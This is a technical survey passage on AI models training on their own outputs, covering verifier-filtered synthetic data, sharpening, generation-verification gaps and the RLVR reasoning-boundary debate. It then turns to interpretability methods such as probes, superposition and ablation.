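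The theorem has three strong premises. First, the model fits its training data perfectly. Second, the check on generated answers is always correct, which rules out the always-accepted errors in the table above. Third, the labeler correctly answers at least a share $\beta$ of any set of problems, including the hard ones left over from earlier rounds. Under these premises, at most a share $1-\beta$ of the unsolved problems remains after each round. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people solving the leftover problems unaided would probably do worse each round, but argue that they could instead correct the model's nearly right solutions.

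In the experiments, the labeler was the original Gemma model. It had a fixed number of attempts, which it could concentrate on fewer and fewer problems. The answer key and test cases determined which attempts were passed on, so the outside information came from them rather than from a more capable source.

### Where repeated selection leads

A verifier can also select for taste. Midjourney, an image service, gives users four versions of a picture, and the one a user chooses to enlarge can end up in a public dataset. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a choice among $K$ samples, in which the user picks sample $k$ with probability

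$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

The reward $r(x)$ measures how much users like $x$. For very large $K$, each round of selection multiplies the model's distribution by $e^{r(x)}$, up to a constant, so after $t$ rounds the distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model's distribution. The same distribution maximises the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta=1/t$, for moving away from the starting model. Each round of selection therefore has the same effect as weakening that penalty, even though nobody has trained a reward model.

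For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model's samples can reach. The reward keeps rising until all samples have the same reward. If the first model gives samples with reward exactly $r_*$ a positive probability, the loop converges to its distribution restricted to those samples. They keep their relative frequencies and everything else disappears. The proof assumes that each model fits the selected data perfectly and that everyone shares one fixed set of preferences.

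The team tested this on CIFAR-10, generating 50,000 images a round and keeping 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the image showed an airplane, the model was producing mostly airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any class. But the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

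Mixing in real data limits this. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of selected synthetic data to real data, and $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution never exceeds

$$-\log\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big)$$

The condition requires the synthetic share to be below $1/K$, which is a quarter when users choose among four images. With one-third synthetic images, the classes in the CIFAR-10 test stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

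Real data give less protection against people who select maliciously. In experiments in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the damage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that users' preferences are fixed. If users come to like what the model shows them, their preferences can shift with its output, and diversity can still collapse.

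Yi and colleagues study a verifier that has imperfect knowledge of the truth rather than preferences. They use linear regression with true parameters $\theta^\star$. The verifier expects parameters near a centre $\theta_c$ and accepts a data point if its output is close enough to the prediction from $\theta_c$. They assume that $\theta^\star$ lies within the verifier's margin of error around $\theta_c$, that the real data cover every direction well, and that the synthetic inputs lie along fixed perpendicular directions, with equal numbers of points accepted in each.

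In one round, filtering removes outputs far from the verifier's expectation, which reduces the random error left from the first fit but also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$. The estimate improves if the synthetic sample is large and the verifier's bias is small enough.

Over many rounds, the bias decides the outcome. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between $\theta_c$ and the estimate after $k$ rounds. With $d$ parameters, noise variance $\sigma^2$, $n_j$ accepted samples per direction in round $j$, and some constant $\rho<1$,

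$$D_k\;\le\;\rho^{2k}D_0+d\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\rho^{2i-1}}{n_{k-i}}$$

The first term vanishes, and the second does too if the sample size keeps growing, so the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ rather than to the true value. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the limit.

Early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value of a single parameter is 0, the verifier's centre is 0.1, the first estimate is −0.5, and each round reduces its distance to the centre by a fifth. After eight rounds the estimate is almost exactly 0, but further rounds move it towards 0.1. If the first estimate were +0.5 instead, it would improve every round and its error would level off at 0.1.

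Even with a constant sample size $n$, the second term stays below $\frac{d\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}$, whereas without a verifier the error would grow without limit. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, make the stronger claim that with a trained filter the error vanishes even when the sample size is constant. But their proof assumes that the noise in each round shrinks to zero, which normally requires the sample size to grow.

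Yi and colleagues also trained a VAE on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network scored the generated images for realism, and the VAE was trained on the top 10% for each digit. The best FID was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a VAE trained on all 60,000 real images. The scoring network had been trained on all 60,000, so its selections gave the VAE information about real images outside its own training set. With scoring networks trained on fewer real images, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

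### The model as its own judge

In self-rewarding training, the model that generates the samples also scores them. This requires no answer key, but the model tends to miss its own errors. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) surveys methods that improve models through feedback in words. It reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same errors as the generator, and that internal feedback can't fill gaps in a model's knowledge. This evidence comes from models revising answers while in use, but training on the approved answers would also build the missed errors into the weights.

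Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate text like its own more highly, is another problem. If the chance of acceptance is proportional to $p_t(x)^s$, then the accepted samples follow

$$q(x)\propto p_t(x)^{1+s}$$

which is the same as sampling whole outputs at temperature $1/(1+s)$. This is useful when the most probable answer is right. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and one particular wrong answer has 50%, repeated selection removes the right one.

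Selecting data by the model's own probabilities has had mixed results. It didn't help the eigenvalue model, and filtering by perplexity didn't raise OLMo-2 above its starting score. Llama-2 did improve when trained on summaries it had selected itself. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model having many more articles to choose from than the generator had trained on. But random selection from the same articles didn't beat the generator, so the model's choices also mattered.

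Checking outputs with a program avoids self-preference because the result doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. A proof checker tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it accepts practically no invalid proofs, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Other automatic checks miss more errors. Incomplete software tests accept some faulty programs, and an answer key accepts bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. These errors can spread like the always-accepted answers in the table above. Tayal and colleagues also point out that reliable checks exist only for tasks with verifiable answers.

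### Moving a model away from its own samples

Generated data can also improve a model by showing which direction to avoid. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, call their version SIMS. They generate images with a trained diffusion model, then fine-tune a copy of it on those images alone, which makes the copy worse. At each denoising step, both networks estimate a score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. SIMS starts from the original model's score $s_r$ and moves away from the copy's score $s_s$:

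$$s=(1+\omega)\,s_r-\omega\,s_s$$

On ImageNet-512, a dataset of large photographs, the original model had an FID of 2.56, the worsened copy 6.07, and the combination 1.73. The team also repeated the procedure for 100 rounds and found settings of the strength $\omega$ at which the models didn't deteriorate.

SIMS has to run two networks for every image. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the same idea to the weights instead, which leaves a single network:

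$$\theta_{\text{Neon}}=(1+w)\,\theta_r-w\,\theta_s$$

Here $\theta_r$ are the original weights and $\theta_s$ the weights after brief fine-tuning on the model's own samples.

| Model and images | FID before | FID after | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-VP (diffusion), CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.75% |
| EDM-VP (diffusion), faces | 2.39 | 1.12 | 0.85% |
| Flow matching, CIFAR-10 | 3.5 | 2.32 | 3.2% |
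| xAR-L (autoregressive), ImageNet-256 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 0.36% |
| VAR-d16 (autoregressive), ImageNet-256 | 3.30 | 2.01 | 0.64% |

People usually sample with settings such as low temperature or top-k, which favour typical outputs. Fine-tuning on these samples therefore makes the model narrower, and reversing that change makes it broader. *Neon* proves that a small reversed step lowers the error on real data if the gradients from real and synthetic data point in broadly opposite directions. Its proof that they do assumes that the model is already close to the best one and that its errors are in the same direction as the sampler's bias.

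A Gaussian shows why that last condition matters. Reversing the effect of low-temperature samples always increases the model's variance, which helps if the variance was too low and hurts if it was too high. Alemohammad and colleagues argue that the condition normally holds near a good model if the sampler favours typical outputs. If it favours unusual outputs, they expect the reverse step to do harm and ordinary training on the samples to help.

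The measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. As the strength $w$ increased, precision fell steadily, while recall rose to a peak near the value of $w$ that gave the best FID. Fine-tuning on artificially corrupted photographs and reversing the resulting change to the model gave no improvement, so the method doesn't work with just any bad data. Samples from a different type of image model helped, but less than the model's own samples did.

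These gains are consistent with the earlier result that a model can't expect to learn more about the real distribution from its own samples. That result concerned unbiased fits, whose errors have no predictable direction, while SIMS and Neon correct errors whose direction the developer can guess. The developers also used a little outside information when they tuned the strength of the correction by FID, which compares the output with real images.

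## Whether self-training adds ability or sharpens what is there

A model that trains on its own selected samples often scores higher afterwards. It may have gained a new ability, or it may only have become more likely to give answers it could already produce. In the second case, the gains must stop once the model has concentrated its probability on those answers.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the word "sharpening" for any process that moves a model towards the responses it rates most highly, without outside feedback. The simplest rating is the model's own log-probability for a response. Reinforcement learning on this rating, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the original model $p$, ideally raises each of $p$'s probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$ and renormalises them. This has the same effect as the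 self-preference described in the previous section.

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With $\beta=1/9$ the exponent is ten, and raising each probability to that power and renormalising gives about 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01. If the first answer is right, accuracy on this question nearly doubles. If the second is right, accuracy falls from 35% to 21%. If the third is right, it falls from 25% to about 1%, and the model almost loses the ability to answer correctly.

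Another way to sharpen is to draw several responses, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. With five draws per question, this method keeps the first answer about 92% of the time, so it sharpens even faster.

Huang and colleagues argue that sharpening can help because a model's most probable response is hard to find, even though the probability of any given response is easy to compute. Suppose a response starts with token A with probability 0.6 or token B with probability 0.4. A leads to three equally likely continuations, and B leads to only one. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, chooses A and ends with a response of probability 0.2. The most probable response starts with B and has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding is only guaranteed to find the most probable response if that response has a probability above one half. Sharpening can raise its probability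 above that level, which removes the need to search for it each time.

The search requires the model to produce the response in the first place. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows with the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand, the method needs on the order of a thousand samples per prompt. They also prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this cost, but only for model classes with a helpful structure.

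In one set of experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat sampling a single response for every combination of model and task. It often, but not always, beat greedy decoding too. With Llama-3.2-3B, the model's probabilities were sometimes too poor a guide to the quality of its responses. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method favoured short responses that left out useful reasoning.

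The team then fine-tuned on the selected responses. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, improved on greedy decoding by 19% on competition mathematics and by under 2% on school mathematics. These gains are probably larger than is typical, because the team chose combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

### The generation-verification gap

Sharpening improves a model only if the model rates its right answers above its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a generator $f$, and let $\hat u_g$ be the score that a verifier $g$ gives each answer. A function $w$ turns scores into weights, for example 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Then

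$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

where $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the generator's distribution after reweighting. In the previous section's example, filtering raised the share of right answers from 20% to 69%, which is a gap of 49 points. For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

A model that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap on each question by the model's error rate on that question. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, this relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

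Models from several families each generated 128 answers per question and then judged their own answers. On mathematics, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all the judging methods, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before judging. With the most reliable of these methods, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining.

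The gap was close to zero on trivia. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of the questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed this by less than a third of a percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a correct trivia answer as to produce it.

On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters, had a large gap, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but the 7B version gained nothing. Some models may therefore be unable to verify answers that are easy to check in principle.

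When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models also became less likely to give even one correct answer in many attempts, possibly because they kept giving the same wrong answers to some questions.

Some of the gain in accuracy came from better formatting, not from the gap. After one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their filtered answers had, because fine-tuning had taught them to put the answer in the format the scoring program required. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much mathematics a model has learned from its own output.

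### A model of the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Lower values are meant to indicate greater ability. The gap $G=U_s-U_v$ drives both down:

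$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha(kG-b),\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta(kG-b),\qquad \alpha>\beta$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially towards $b/k$, and progress stops when it gets there. The solver's uncertainty ends at

$$U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\Big(G_0-\frac bk\Big)$$

When $b=0$, suppose the solver starts with an uncertainty of 1.0 and the verifier with 0.6. If the verifier never improves ($\beta=0$), the solver stops improving at the verifier's level of 0.6. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both end at 0.2. A verifier that improves during training therefore lowers the plateau, but the loop still reaches one.

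Sun and colleagues assumed these equations instead of deriving them from how networks learn. The curves fitted ten epochs of training well, with $R^2$ above 0.9, but many other curves that level off would probably fit too. The selection step also favours answers with low uncertainty, which makes a positive gap likely whether or not the model can recognise correct answers. A model that becomes certain of a wrong answer therefore counts as improved.

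In their experiments, accuracy rose on the problems used for training. Phi-4-mini, for example, went from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics. Adding answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, changed the final accuracy by between −0.8 and +3.4 points on average. As the equations predict, it made little difference whether the team added these answers early, late or evenly.

### Training a model to verify

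If verification limits the loop, one could train the model to verify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. One rewarded a model for solving problems. The other only rewarded it for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, along with accuracy at judging another model's solutions:

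| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained to verify solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. At 7B, the model trained to verify also used about a quarter as many tokens per solution. Training to solve didn't make the two smaller models better at judging solutions, and it made the 3B model worse at it.

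Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves generation, but learning to generate doesn't improve verification. The 7B model is an exception, because training it to generate improved its verification by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training it to verify did. It is also the largest model they tested, so the asymmetry may weaken with size.

The model in this experiment used outside information to improve. An answer key labelled each solution as right or wrong, and the model learned to predict those labels. The team also dropped problems where every attempt had failed, so the verification training used only problems the model could sometimes solve.

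### Verifying facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that models can verify facts better than they can state them, at least for part of their training, whereas Song and colleagues' trivia result suggests that they can't. They fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell true versions from false ones before they could produce the answer when asked. With enough training, this gap between recognising and producing answers usually closed. During further training on unrelated facts, the models forgot how to produce the answers much sooner than how to recognise them.

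Commercial models behaved similarly on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score about 50% of the time, but accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

The two results are compatible because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues gave the models candidates that included the right answer. Song and colleagues' models judged only answers they had produced themselves, and a model probably has trouble rejecting a wrong answer that it rated likely enough to produce. A model might therefore recognise a fact when given it, but be unable to use that knowledge in a loop where it has to produce the fact itself.

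When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. If such a model filtered generated text for its own training, it could let outdated claims back into the data, though the study didn't test self-training.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Self-training that uses an outside checker isn't limited by the model's own judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), used in *DeepSeek-R1*, an automatic checker scores the model's attempts, and the model trains on them. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that the original (base) model couldn't.

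They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. The base model solves easy ones 50% of the time and hard ones 2% of the time. After training, it solves easy ones 96% of the time and hard ones never:

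| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who asks once, but it can solve fewer of the problems.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this kind of crossover for several model families and training algorithms, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them at large $k$. The base models could also already sample the solutions that the trained models produced. The paper concludes that the base model bounds what RLVR can achieve, whereas distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from a teacher.

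A correct checker doesn't always protect rare solutions, because it can reward them only when the model produces them. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with groups of 16 attempts per question. At that size, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time yields no correct attempt in about 72% of groups. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so it gives no signal, while updates from other problems keep changing the same weights.

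*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a distinction similar to the one in the sharpening example. Training helps when a model's most frequent answer is correct, and can do harm when the model produces the correct answer less often than another. The paper proposes a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems of the second kind. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving the base model's ability to solve problems. The method doesn't enable the model to solve new ones, which the paper says would take something else, such as search, tools or distillation.

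Several replies report solutions that the base model didn't find. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a vision-language model to solve mazes. On mazes with two or more turns, the base model found no solution in up to 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. This doesn't prove the paper's claim that the base model contained no valid solutions, because a maze that a model solves on 0.6% of attempts would still produce 512 failures in a row about 5% of the time. But the lack of any success across many mazes suggests a much lower rate, so the improvement is large even if the base model's success rate wasn't exactly zero.

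*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark the model hadn't trained on. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more problems, which increasingly offset these gains. Restricting the updates to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

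Luck could account for some of these new solutions. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of solving it within another 256 attempts, even without further training. The paper includes an analysis of this sampling noise. The result of the experiment with restricted updates is harder to explain by luck, because it compares overall scores instead of following only problems the model failed at first.

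*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly supports both views. Solving a long problem requires getting every step right, so the success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the long one 12% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model would almost never solve in a few hundred attempts.

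The length of training may also matter. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first reinforces tokens that are already probable, which narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Once those tokens have stabilised, further training can shift probability to rare but useful tokens and widen the range again. This conflicts with the finding that losses increasingly offset gains, unless the later training is designed to preserve rare solutions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that ordering the training problems into a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

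Neither side's test settles what a model can do in principle. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible for a base model, and zero successes only put an upper bound on its success rate. Large $k$ also inflates the score of a model that guesses. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, uniform guessing finds the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Unless someone also checks the reasoning, lucky guesses may explain part of why a base model catches up at large $k$.

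Defining ability as what a model can solve within a stated number of attempts avoids part of the dispute. By that standard, RLVR adds some abilities and removes others, and the balance depends on the training problems and how long training lasts. The trained model is usually preferable for getting one good answer, though someone who has a checker and can run hundreds of attempts may prefer the base model.

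### Loops that invent their own tasks

RLVR needs a supply of problems, which people usually provide. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, two systems from 2025, the model also writes the problems.

In Absolute Zero, a model proposes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check that the task is valid and that the solution works. If $\bar p$ is the model's success rate on a task, the proposer's reward is

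$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}1-\bar p & \text{if } \bar p>0\\ 0 & \text{if } \bar p=0\end{cases}$$

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a task that the solver solves in one of eight attempts, and no reward for a task that it always or never solves. This pushes the proposer towards the hardest tasks from which the solver can still learn.

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The system takes the solver's most common answer as correct, and no program checks it. The challenger earns the most reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer.

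This creates a problem that Absolute Zero avoids. In the sharpening example, 40% of attempts give the most common answer, which is close to the favoured level of disagreement, so the challenger receives a high reward. The solver then trains towards that answer, whether or not it is right. The challenger learns to generate questions on which the solver's attempts disagree, and the majority answer is less reliable on these than on questions where nearly all attempts agree.

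Yang and colleagues separate data that a model gets by interacting with an environment, such as by running code, from data that it generates entirely from its own parameters. By this division, Absolute Zero belongs to the first group, and R-Zero's questions and labels belong to the second. New questions can delay the point at which a loop runs out of useful problems. But if a loop stalls because of agreement on wrong answers, which Song and colleagues suspect happened in their own loops, the same problem would carry over to new questions.

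The proposer determines which tasks the model trains on, even when the interpreter is reliable. The interpreter can confirm that a program returns 17, but not that predicting this output teaches the model anything useful outside programming.

### "No outside data, therefore no new ability"

People sometimes argue that a model can't gain abilities by training on its own output because it receives no outside data. The argument depends on the assumptions that no information enters during training, that processing can't create information, and that a model needs new information to gain abilities.

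Most successful loops violate the assumption that no information enters. An answer key adds up to one bit each time it marks an attempt right or wrong, and even one bit can have a large effect. In the example with three answers, a correct checker would move all the probability to the right answer, even from a starting probability of 0.25, while sharpening would have nearly eliminated that answer.

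The claim that processing can't create information is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. If a new model $\theta'$ learns about the original data $D$ only through the old model $\theta$, then

$$I(D;\theta')\le I(D;\theta)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A closed loop therefore can't recover a date of birth that the model never learned. This fits the near-zero gap on trivia.

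The last assumption fails because many abilities are limited by computation rather than information. A Sudoku puzzle with a single solution determines every missing number, so the solution adds no information, but a solver still has to find it. A model that searches through many attempts, recognises the correct grid and trains on it can later produce such grids with less search. Huang and colleagues describe this kind of self-improvement as computational, not statistical. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, is the best-known example of how much a system can gain from computation when the rules of a game provide a way to check results.

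More computation doesn't replace a correct checker. A model that makes a thousand attempts at each question and treats its most common answer as correct will become more consistent, even on questions where that answer is wrong. The Sudoku puzzles contained all the information the 7B Qwen-2 model needed, but it couldn't check its grids reliably enough to benefit. A closed loop can therefore add an ability only on tasks where the model or the problem already contains the necessary information, the model sometimes finds a solution, and a checker can recognise it.

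## What a feature is and how one is extracted from a network

The evidence about self-training so far has come from outside the models, from their samples and test scores. To find out what changes inside them, researchers look for features, but they use the word in several ways. A claim that a language model has a feature for French can mean that:

- one can tell from the model's activations whether a text is French
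- a particular direction in activation space responds to French, so activations lie further along it for French text than for other text
- changing the activations along a direction changes the output accordingly, for example by making the model write in French.

A property can be readable from a network's activations without affecting the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found such a case in BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. A simple classifier reading BERT's last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, while always giving the more common answer would score 59%. After the researchers removed this information from the activations, BERT predicted 94.2% of words correctly, compared with 94.0% before.

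This result is limited because BERT could see the word it was predicting, which made the task easy. With the word hidden, removing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may have already used the information. The experiment still shows that readable information may have little effect from that point in the network onwards, which is enough to separate the two claims.

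### Detecting and producing

Some features detect something in the input, and others promote something in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives an example of each. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary". When the researchers added it to the activations at high strength, the model just repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". When they added a feature that scored high on a test of its effect on the output, the model produced fluent and meaningful text.

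People usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, so the name describes what the feature detects. The name can be a poor guide to what the feature makes the model write.

For directions near the last layer, one can estimate the effect on the output directly. The logit of token $k$ is roughly $u_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the residual stream and $u_k$ is a vector of weights for that token. Adding $\alpha$ times a direction $d$ then raises the logit by about

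$$\alpha\,(u_k\cdot d)$$

The estimate ignores normalisation and any remaining layers. Features that detect something also affect a generator's output, but only through later layers.

### Superposition

Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. The simplest example has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If the features have strengths $a_1,a_2,a_3\ge0$, the activation is $h=a_1d_1+a_2d_2+a_3d_3$, and reading the first feature off with a dot product gives

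$$d_1\cdot h=a_1-\tfrac12a_2-\tfrac12a_3$$

When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the strengths exactly. When the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the activation is zero and the information is lost.

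This is tolerable if features are rarely active together. If each of three features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together half the time.

Larger spaces can hold many more directions with little overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. On average, each direction's largest absolute cosine with any other is only about 0.15. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some properties in real networks may not correspond to single directions.

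### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. The linear version computes

$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

and the learned vector $w$ is a candidate direction for the property. To train it, a researcher collects activations for labelled inputs, fits $w$ and $b$, and measures accuracy on new inputs.

High accuracy may only mean that the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, with parts of speech as the real task, they found:

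| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have memorised much of it. Selectivity also changes how layers within a network compare. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

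*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was the least selective on a control task but the most selective by another test. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps predict the control task's random labels. Activations usually identify the word, so a probe that reads word identity well will also do well on the control task.

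A control should therefore allow the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would give the right answer when transplanted into a direct answer. Activations from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could succeed by using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, which shows that they used more than position.

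### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature from the activations and lets the network carry on. For a single direction $w$, the new activation is

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Other directions often carry the same information, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the step. They trained a linear probe, removed its directions, trained another on what remained, and stopped when a new probe scored within a point of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions. These are some of their results with the predicted word visible:

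| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, before | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

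Removing the fine categories required removing 585 directions, and the control shows that a large part of the damage came from removing so many. Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal across the six properties tested, though six is a small sample.

A network may still use a property even if removing it has no effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed even the labels that a model had to predict and found little change in its performance. Other directions probably still carried enough of the information.

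A probe's statistical significance is also a weak guide to whether its direction affects a model's behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) used probes to find directions for capitulation, a language model's tendency to give up its answer. Ablating a direction whose probe scored 0.632, significantly above chance, had no effect on behaviour, and nor did ablating one that scored 0.710. Ablating one that scored 0.778 reduced the number of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, and the paper doesn't propose one.

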